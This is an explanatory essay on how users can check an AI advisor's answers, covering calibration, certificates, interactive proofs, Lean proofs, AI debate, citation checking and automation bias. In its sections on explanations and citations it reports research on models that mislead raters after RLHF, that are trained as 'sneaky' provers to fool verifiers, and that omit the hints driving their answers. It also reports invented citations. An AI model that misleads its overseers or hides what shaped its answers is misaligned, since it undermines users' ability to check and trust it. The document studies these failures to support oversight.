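In the first stage of training, a model learns to produce text like the text it has read. Spelling follows patterns that the model can learn, but birthdays don't. If a birthday is missing from the training data, the model can't distinguish a true statement about it from a false one.

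Kalai and colleagues show that a model that can't tell true statements from false ones can't avoid producing false ones either. Their argument turns any language model into a classifier, which labels a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that, roughly,

share of false statements the model produces ≥ 2 × share of statements the classifier gets wrong

They also prove that, for facts without a pattern, the error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model just out of this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once matter because they indicate how many others don't appear at all. Turing used the same idea to estimate how much a sample has missed.

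A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but then its output wouldn't resemble its training text. The result therefore applies to models that match that text well. False answers aren't inevitable in a finished product, since a program that looked up questions in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never make up an answer.

The second stage of training could teach models to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right averages p points by guessing and gets none by declining, so it should always guess. Of ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

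Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess is then worth making only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which is true exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure should expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it does better to decline.

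The tenant could put such a threshold in their own request, but it would work only if the model had some usable sign of its own errors. DeepSeek-V3 gave its wrong birthdays despite the instruction to answer only if it knew.

Developers can also reward calibration directly. Wang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B with the reward

z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, while one given with 10% confidence scores −0.01. The training brought average confidence closer to average accuracy, but the AUROC didn't rise.

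This is because a model trained this way learns only from the confidence figures it tries. Qwen3-8B almost never tried a low one, so it seldom learned that low figures are rewarded when an answer is wrong. It could still improve its calibration by giving every answer a slightly lower figure than before, but that would make it more like Translator A than Translator B. When Wang and colleagues first trained models on examples with a full range of confidence figures, both calibration and discrimination improved.

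### Errors made with high certainty

Someone who could see the hidden probabilities would still miss some errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that a model gives with high certainty even though it can produce the right ones. They took trivia questions that a model answered correctly every time and added an introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and the model then got some of them wrong.

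The researchers then measured the model's certainty in three ways, including the probability of the first token of the answer and the semantic entropy across repeated answers. For each measure, they found the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still fell on the "certain" side.

Training a model to follow instructions seemed to increase its certainty in these errors. About 20% of them had a probability of at least 0.5 in the basic version of one Mistral model, and about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9 in the version trained to follow instructions. Many of the high-certainty errors also recurred when the question had a different introduction. For a Llama model, the high-certainty errors under the two introductions overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors.

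These were small open models, with at most 27 billion parameters, and the researchers had chosen introductions that tended to cause errors. But the tenant still has a reason to ask about clause 14 plainly at least once, in a new chat without the story of the move, because the plain question can bring back the right answer for errors like these.

### What people infer from the wording

Most users never see a percentage, so they judge confidence from the way an answer reads. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information about a model's confidence is lost when people judge it this way. They took the confidence of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o from their token probabilities. They showed people each question with the model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

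The models' hidden confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance, and generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better on it.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their actual confidence. They also varied the length of the explanations. People's confidence in the answers followed the wording closely, and they trusted long explanations more than short ones. But long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People's AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence.

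One possible cause is that companies train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. So if the tenant asks for a fuller explanation of clause 14, they will probably feel surer afterwards, even if the answer of thirty days is wrong.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matches its hidden confidence. They kept only the cases where the two agreed, such as those where the explanation expressed doubt and the model's confidence was low. People's estimates were then better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The models in these experiments are old, but the gap could exist in any model whose wording doesn't reflect its hidden confidence.

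Matched wording improved people's estimates, but it didn't make the answers they chose on the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Across all these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Confidence figures can do harm if they are badly calibrated. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) describes an experiment in which 135 people identified objects in distorted photographs with help from one of three AI systems. Some people saw only the system's best guess, and others saw how confident it was in each option. With the most accurate system, seeing the confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14%. With the least accurate one, it lowered them by 23%.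 The researchers suggest that people may have done worse when they saw this system's confidence because it was also the worst calibrated, but their experiment couldn't separate the effects of accuracy and calibration.

### When a confident source is caught in an error

People hold misplaced confidence against a source once they discover it. In 2007 Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had people read testimony from witnesses who expressed different degrees of confidence. At first, people found the confident witnesses more credible. When they learned of an error, a witness who had been confident about that detail lost more credibility than one who had been unsure of it, and the unsure witness could end up more credible.

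This reaction makes sense. Suppose the tenant doesn't know whether the answers the translator gives with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time or only 80%. They would be wrong 1% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second, so a single wrong answer is strong evidence of overconfidence. A wrong answer given with 55% confidence would be very little evidence of it.

But in the experiment, the researchers revealed the error. If nobody catches the translator's mistakes, it will keep the credibility its confidence earned. To have a chance of catching one, the tenant can ask for a confidence figure with every answer they can check, such as the rent or the size of the deposit.

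### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Suppose the tenant could check hundreds of answers and found that the translator was right on 80% of those it gave with 80% confidence, 90% of those it gave with 90%, and so on. This wouldn't prove that its confidence reflects any knowledge of leases. Translator A can pass the same test by giving every answer the same confidence, although it would have to know its overall accuracy.

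Suppose a forecaster announces a chance of rain every morning and sees every evening whether it rained. In 1998 the economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that such a forecaster can become as well calibrated as they like in the long run, even if they know nothing about the weather and whatever the weather does.

No fixed rule can achieve this. If it rained whenever the forecast was below 50% and stayed dry otherwise, every forecast would be badly wrong. The forecaster has to choose partly at random, and the weather must not depend on the random choice.

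In a simpler version of the method, which Foster published in 1999, the forecaster keeps a record for each figure they use. If it has rained too often on the days they gave 40% and too seldom on the days they gave 50%, they choose between the two at random. If it then rains, choosing 50% improves that figure's record, while choosing 40% worsens its record. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. With the right odds, these effects roughly balance on average in either weather. The errors in each record then grow more slowly than the number of days, so the forecaster ends up close to calibrated.

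Alvaro Sandroni extended the result in 2003 to a wide class of tests. His theorem covers every test that meets these conditions:

- It ends after a fixed number of forecasts.
- It uses only the forecasts and the outcomes.
- A forecaster who announces the true probabilities is almost certain to pass, whatever those probabilities are.

If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing the test, one who knows only the rules of the test can also pass with at least a 95% chance, whatever happens. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. A forecaster who knew nature's probabilities could announce them and have at least a 95% chance of passing. In games of this kind, a player who can choose at random does just as well without knowing the opponent's strategy, so there must be one random strategy that gives the forecaster the same chance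 against anything nature does.

A test that also requires discrimination can fall outside the theorem. For example, a test that requires an AUROC of at least 0.8 would fail Translator A. But it would also fail an honest forecaster in a place where the chance of rain is the same every day, so it doesn't meet Sandroni's third condition. Another way around the theorem is to compare forecasters. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that a test can distinguish an informed forecaster from an uninformed one if it has forecasts from both, but a tenant with a sole advisor has only one set.

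The translator couldn't use Foster's method on the lease, because nobody tells it after each clause whether it was right. The tenant doesn't find out either, so they can't test the translator's calibration on the lease. They have to estimate it from texts with known translations, such as the thirty clauses of the sample lease.

Suppose the translator reports 95% confidence on twenty of those clauses and gets all twenty right. By the same calculation as for any clean record, its error rate when it reports 95% could still be as high as 14%. The tenant must also assume that 95% means the same for clause 14 as for the sample, which is risky if clause 14 is harder. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to be calibrated, then moved it from one set of maths problems to a harder one. Its accuracy fell by 39.1%, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

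## Checking the proofs, reasons and citations the advisor supplies

The tenant can't interpret the translator's 95% without knowing its record. But for some questions, an advisor can supply material that lets the user verify the answer without trusting the advisor. Computer scientists call this a certificate.

### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online with the words "divides RSA-260". RSA Security made RSA-260, a 260-digit number, by multiplying two secret primes, and published it as a challenge. According to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, finding the factors took about 4,900 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics chip), worth about $414,000. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*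 points out that anyone can confirm the result with a single division.

The article also reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI, but kjfriedo's summary of Lu's later account describes AI agents that helped write and tune the software. Checking whether the number divides RSA-260 doesn't require knowing which account is correct.

Later that month, Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to help factor the larger RSA-896. This took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). The two factors that Weis (2026) published in *RSA-896* have 135 digits each and end in 919 and 489. The last three digits of a product depend only on the last three digits of the numbers multiplied, so a reader can start checking by hand. Multiplying 919 by 489 gives 449,391, and RSA-896 does end in 391. A computer can check the other digits instantly.

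Multiplying the factors in full always exposes a wrong pair. The user doesn't need to know how often the advisor is right, and the check works whether the error is unstable, systematic or deliberate, even if every other AI model would have made it too.

Many answers have no short proof. An advisor can prove that a sudoku has a solution by showing the completed grid, but there may be no short way to prove that a sudoku has none. Nor has anyone proved that finding solutions is ever much harder than checking them. This is roughly the question of whether P, the problems a computer can solve quickly, equals NP, the problems whose solutions it can check quickly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is 96% confident that the two differ (Aaronson 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

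### Checking a matrix product with coin tosses

Sometimes the user can check an answer without a certificate, by choosing a test at random. Suppose an advisor multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, and gives the product as C. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the result with much less computation.

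The user tosses a coin for each column of C to make a list r of zeros and ones. They multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare this with C times r. If C is right, the two always match. For example:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 51]

The semicolons separate the rows. The last entry of C should be 50, not 51. If r is (0, 1), then B times r is (6, 8), and A times that is (22, 50). But C times r is (22, 51), so the user catches the error. If r is (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the user misses the error. Two of the four possible lists for r reveal the error.

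A wrong product never has more than a 1/2 chance of passing. To see why, take any wrong entry of C and suppose the user tosses the coin for its column last. Changing that toss from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides in that row, so at most one of the two results can make the difference zero. After 20 independent tests, the chance that a wrong product has passed them all is at most

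(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

For the large matrices, 20 tests take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion. Someone who had thought the answer 1% likely to be right should be more than 99.98% sure of it if it passes them all.

The earlier checks depended on guesses about how the translator behaves when it is wrong. Freivalds' test accepts any given wrong product with probability at most 1/2, as long as the advisor can't predict the coin tosses. A program that triples numbers instead of doubling them can pass every linearity test, but Freivalds' test can catch this kind of consistent error because it checks the claimed product C against the matrices A and B that the user supplied.

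### Programs that check other programs

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a general theory in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). A program checker takes a program and one of its answers, and may run the program on further inputs of its own choosing. It must meet two conditions:

- If the program is right on every input, the checker almost certainly accepts the answer.
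- If this particular answer is wrong, the checker almost certainly reports a fault.

If this answer is right but the program is wrong elsewhere, the checker may accept or reject it. The checker tests the answer the user cares about, whereas a test on sample questions estimates how often the program is wrong.

One of their checkers is for programs that compare networks, such as two maps that show cities as dots and roads as lines. The maps are equivalent if renaming the cities on one turns it into the other. For large maps, it can be hard to tell whether this is possible.

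Suppose the program answers that the maps differ. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, shuffles the names of its cities, and asks the program whether the shuffled map is equivalent to the first map. If the maps differ, a correct program will answer yes exactly when the checker chose the first map. If they are equivalent, the shuffled map gives no information about which one the checker chose, so the program's answer will match the coin only half the time. The chance that a wrong answer passes 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

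If the program reports that the maps are equivalent, the checker uses the program to find the renaming. It marks a city on the first map, marks each city on the second in turn, and runs the program to find which pair of marked maps is still equivalent. Once it has matched every city, it can compare the roads directly.

The checker gets all its answers from the program under test, as Roxanne got all her readings from her gauge. But the program can fail the check, because the checker compares those answers with independent information, either its own coin tosses or the roads on the maps.

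The map test would not work for the tenant's German. Suppose the translator says that two clauses mean different things, and the tenant secretly picks one, pastes it into a new chat and asks which of the two it is. Because the clauses are worded differently, the translator could answer correctly every time by comparing letters, even if the clauses mean the same thing. The map test works only because shuffling removes every difference except the one in question.

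### Questioning a much stronger prover

An interactive proof extends this kind of questioning to an opponent that can adapt its answers. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, defines it as an exchange in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that has only a reasonable amount of time. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim (completeness), and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one, whatever strategy the prover uses (soundness).

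Take a claim about a sum. The formula

g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy

has the values 0, 1, 2 and 6 when x and y are each 0 or 1, so the total is 9. Suppose the prover claims that it is 10. The verifier asks for the total over y alone, with x left open. The true answer is the line 7x + 1, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 1 and 8, which add up to 9. To defend its claim, the prover has to send a false line, such as 8x + 1.

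Two different lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks x at random from a billion numbers, the false line will almost certainly differ from the true one at that x. At x = 5, for example, the false line gives 41 instead of 36, so the prover has to defend another false claim. The verifier then does the same with y. Every input now has a value, so the verifier can calculate g itself and show that the prover's claim is false.

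With two inputs, adding up the four values is easier than questioning the prover. With 50 inputs there are more than a quadrillion values, but questioning the prover takes only 50 rounds. In harder formulas the lines become curves, which can cross more than once. If they can cross up to three times, the prover has at most a 150 in a billion chance of getting a lie through all 50 rounds.

Adi Shamir built on this method to prove that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. No other problems have interactive proofs, so the result is known as IP = PSPACE.

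Two provers who can't communicate can prove even more. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) recounts how the inventors of this method compared the provers to suspects trying to cover up a crime. The verifier can ask one prover about several parts of an enormous solution and the other about just one of those parts. The second prover doesn't know what the first was asked, so if they make up answers to suit each question, they will eventually contradict each other. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that this works for every problem in NEXP, including problems whose solutions are too long for the verifier to read. This result is known as MIP = NEXP, and computer scientists believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE.

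The two provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, so they don't have to be independent sources. In principle, two new chats with the same model could serve as the provers, provided that neither could see the other's questions. Agreement between copies is poor evidence when a user only asks for a second opinion, but here the questions are designed to expose a shared lie.

Companies already use related methods to verify computations on blockchains. A proof of this kind could in principle show that a particular model produced an answer, and so that the letting agency hadn't substituted another one. It wouldn't show that the translation was correct. To prove that, someone would have to express "clause 14 requires thirty days" as a mathematical claim about the German text, and nobody knows how to do this without already understanding German.

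### Training models to prove their answers

An AI model that can solve a problem can't necessarily prove its answer. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained small models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers (the largest number that divides both exactly) and to prove that their answers were correct.

For 84 and 30 the answer is 6. The model also has to supply two multipliers, here −1 and 3, such that

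−1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6

An advisor might say that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and give the equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6 as part of a proof. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left-hand side, and so must divide 6. No common divisor can therefore be larger than 6, and 6 divides both numbers. A wrong answer can't have a valid proof, so a user who checks these steps can confirm the answer without another source.

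An ordinary model found the divisor almost every time but gave no proof. After training on examples of successful proofs, a model proved its answer 60.3% of the time. Further training that rewarded proofs the verifier accepted raised this to 78.3%, and training on proofs with intermediate steps written out raised it to 96%. An accepted proof shows that the answer is correct, but a failed proof is only a weak warning of an error, because the model usually had the right answer anyway.

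The verifier here is a fixed program that people wrote for one problem. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) train the verifier as well, which could extend the method to problems for which nobody can write a verifier. But a trained verifier may have weaknesses that a prover learns to exploit, so training alone doesn't guarantee that it will work against every prover.

People also make mistakes when they check. The usual theory assumes that the verifier carries out every step exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops that assumption to study a fallible person reviewing a model's answer. If someone has a 5% chance of misreading each passed test as a failure, a right answer will get through 20 tests without a false alarm only 36% of the time. If they have misunderstood the procedure, they may make the same mistake in every round, so more rounds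 won't help.

### What a proof checker guarantees

In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s. For a table of four numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both add up the same products, except that the determinant gives some of them minus signs. Those signs make a short cut possible. The AI systems proved that the permanent has no comparable short cut. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic's result is that computing it for an n × n table by addition and multiplication takes at least

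2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

steps, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. (The Ω allows for a constant factor in the exponent.)

Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic's has about 73,000 lines, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps, regardless of who wrote the proof or how they found it. Aaronson considers this a much higher standard of correctness than journals normally demand.

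*A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, stresses that a Lean certificate establishes only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Someone must still read the statement and its definitions to check that the statement means what they think it does.

The definitions used in VP ≠ VNP must let a computation reuse an intermediate result any number of times. If they allowed only one use, the theorem would be about a weaker kind of computation, and the kernel would also accept its proof. The theorem about the permanent must also exclude number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, where plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. An expert can compare such definitions with a textbook far faster than they could read 73,000 lines.

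An AI that writes the formal statement can easily get it wrong. In *From 67% to 97%*, igorrivin (2026) gave the theorem prover Aristotle 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook. Aristotle produced verified proofs for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formal statements matched the question, so at least 31% of the verified proofs were of the wrong theorem. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean versions of research papers, warns that people still need to check that the formal statements match the originals.

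A careful reader also checks how the Lean code reaches its conclusion, looking for the command "sorry", which lets an author leave out a proof, and for any axioms the author has added. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends testing AI-written code before relying on it, and mentions a bug that Lean's developers found in the kernel. It also gives a reason to want Lean proofs. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, and a sign error has since led OpenAI to retract three of the papers without it.

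Some subjects are harder to formalise than others. Lean requires proofs of facts that people take for granted on paper, for example, that a computer can combine a few strings of zeros and ones in a reasonable time. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes this fact as obvious to any specialist but very complicated to formalise.

The method also works for software. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. A user still has to know which property a proof covers. For example, a proof that a translation app never leaks the lease would not show that the app translated clause 14 correctly.

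### One advisor arguing, or two

Most advice comes with ordinary reasons, which no proof-checking kernel can check. The tenant may ask why clause 14 means thirty days and get an explanation based on grammar and legal background. As Goldman pointed out, such an explanation helps them directly only if they can judge the argument.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues tested how well people do this. Judges answered questions about stories they hadn't read, after hearing from human experts who had read them and could show quotations. In one set-up, called consultancy, a single expert argued for one of two answers, and that answer was wrong half the time. In the other, two experts debated, one for each answer. Judges were right 74% of the time with a consultant and 84% of the time with a debate.

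Consultancy is close to the tenant's situation, except that the consultant was wrong far more often than a good translator would be. Suppose the advisor is right 95% of the time, and the judge accepts 74% of its right answers and rejects 74% of its wrong ones. Only 13% of the answers the judge rejects will be wrong. If the judge switched to the other answer after every rejection, they would be right 74% of the time, compared with 95% if they always believed the advisor.

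Debate helps because each side has a reason to point out what the other has left out. If one debater lies, the honest one can attack the lie, and the dispute narrows until the judge can check what is left. Debate is related to interactive proofs, and *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE.

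Michael and colleagues found signs that when experts are more skilled, judges become more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. They traced 52% of the judges' errors in consultancy to consultants obscuring the relevant evidence, and a more skilled consultant could obscure it more effectively.

AI debaters can help as well. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) used similar questions and had a program confirm that each quotation was in the story. Human judges who read debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for those with no help from the debaters. For weaker AI models acting as judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that an AI model rated most convincing.

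One model could play both sides in these debates, so the tenant could ask the translator to argue for thirty days in one chat and for ninety in another. This might help, but the judges in the debates could read the quotations. The tenant can confirm that a German phrase is in clause 14 but depends on the translator to explain it.

The benefit of debate seems to shrink when the judge can read everything the debaters can. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used AI judges and added problems in mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant a side at random. But compared with judges answering alone, debate clearly helped only on questions about hidden texts. When the AI could choose which answer to defend, as a real advisor does, wrong answers still convinced judges less often in debate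 than in consultancy.

Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested human judges on claims about Covid-19, on which many people already had firm opinions. The judges were 10% more accurate with a debate than with a single AI advisor.

Debate can fail if the honest side can't find the flaw in the other side's argument. Suppose an argument for a false conclusion has 100 steps and only one is wrong. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false but not which step to attack, and a judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem of "obfuscated arguments" in 2020, after seeing human debaters use such arguments to win.

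### When explanations expose an error

Explanations help most when checking them takes less effort than solving the problem. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people. In most of the studies, participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Whether an explanation made people less likely to accept wrong answers depended on how hard the maze was and how easy the explanation was to check. A path drawn through a large maze is easy to check, because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall.

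Most explanations can't be checked as directly as a path through a maze, which is almost a certificate. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on judging reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. The explanations were not very informative as a check, because they weren't much more persuasive for right answers than for wrong ones. The longer explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

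Training a model on people's ratings, a common method known as RLHF, can make its wrong answers harder to detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answer was right. People accepted wrong answers more often after the models were trained this way, by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems, although the models had become no better at the tasks. The training rewarded answers that people rated highly, including wrong answers that looked right.

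Rewarding an advisor for explanations that are easy to check may work better. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a model to solve school maths problems in a way that a smaller model could verify. They also trained it to play a "sneaky" role, producing wrong solutions designed to fool the verifier. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones. Users who don't know whether their advisor is helpful or sneaky therefore can't assume that a clear explanation is honest.

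An explanation may also leave out what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

This doesn't matter if the user can check the argument itself. The factors of RSA-896 multiply correctly however Weis found them. But it matters a lot if the tenant can't judge the grammar and trusts the translator because its reasoning looks careful, since the letting agency's instruction to soften clauses could determine the answer without appearing in the explanation.

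The tenant can ask for an explanation they can check against the page. For example, they could ask which German words in clause 14 give the length of the notice period, and then look for them. If the words aren't there, something is wrong, but if they are, the tenant still needs to find out what they mean.

### Following a citation

A citation can lead the user to a document that somebody other than the advisor wrote. If the user can open and understand that document, they can check the advisor's answer against it. The citation alone is much less useful, because a model can also attach one to a wrong answer.

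An AI advisor may cite a web address that doesn't work. In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a test of eight AI search tools. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, and more than half the answers from Gemini and Grok 3 cited invented or broken addresses.

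Invented references can get past experts too. In January 2026 GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI writing, reported that it had scanned more than 4,800 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found about 100 invented references in around 50 of them. The reviewers could have looked these references up, but checking every reference takes time.

Any user can notice that a cited document is missing, but it is harder to catch a citation to a real document that doesn't support the claim. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu et al., 2025) compared models' answers to medical questions with the sources they cited. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements had no support in the sources, and nearly half of its answers weren't fully supported.

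The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found a similar rate for news. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of the answers. Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests, so current rates may be lower.

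A statement can be true even if the source cited for it doesn't support it. The model may have learned the fact in training and then attached a poor source to it. But the user no longer has independent evidence for the statement and has to take the advisor's word for it.

How well a reader can check a citation depends on what they know about the subject. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search real legal databases. Between 17% and 33% of the tools' answers contained false information or cited a source that didn't support the claim. A lawyer can recognise such errors by opening the cited case, but a tenant may only be able to confirm that the case exists.

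If the translator cites a German statute to support its reading of clause 14, the tenant can find the statute but can't read it. Pasting it into the translator would mean relying on the same source again. An English guide from a tenants' association would be more useful, unless the association generated it with the same AI model. But even a reliable guide would only cover what German leases usually require, which may differ from the terms of this one.

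A printed phrasebook might be enough to check the number itself. If the tenant sees *neunzig* in clause 14 and finds in the phrasebook that it means ninety, they have good reason to doubt the translator's figure of thirty days.

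## What people do when they cannot check an AI

A tenant who looks up *neunzig* in a phrasebook is probably more careful than most users. In experiments, people often follow wrong advice from a machine without checking it, sometimes even when a reliable second source is on the screen.

### Automation bias

Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting it when it would help). They traced much disuse to false alarms. Suppose a fire breaks out on one flight in 10,000, and a detector catches every fire but also goes off on one in 1,000 flights without a fire. About ten of every eleven alarms will be false, so crews may learn to ignore them. A tenant could likewise give up on a check that keeps flagging good translations.

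In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on misuse, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce about six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

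Students with the automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students with only the instruments missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the instruments contradicted them. Automation bias includes both kinds of error, which Skitka's group called omission errors (missing an unannounced event) and commission errors (following a wrong instruction).

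A translator can also cause both kinds of error. If it gives the wrong notice period and the tenant acts on it, the tenant makes a commission error. If its summary of the lease leaves out a clause about paying for repairs, the tenant may make an omission error by never thinking to ask about repairs, and asking again about clause 14 won't reveal the missing clause.

The students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, lower than the actual 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Following the aid still helped them overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the other group.

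Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator test in which almost all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone wouldn't be enough to diagnose a fire.

### An advisor that was always wrong

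The pilots and students had other instruments to look at. Jones and colleagues studied people who had only an AI advisor and their own judgment.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the participant's group, GPT-4.5 argued for the right answer on all, two or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

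In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation, while 128 students in the second experiment did not. The fifth question in both experiments was one the participant felt unsure about, and the advisor answered it correctly about half the time.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. The fifth question was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the advisor always argued for a wrong answer. In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online talked either to GPT-5 or to another participant given the same instructions, and everyone got feedback. The fifth question was one they felt confident about, whether or not they were right.

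The table gives the share of people who adopted the advisor's answer to the fifth question:

| | Advisor had been right on all four | Right on two | Right on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 4, feedback, AI advisor | 90% | 55% | – |
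| Experiment 4, feedback, human advisor | 51% | 45% | – |

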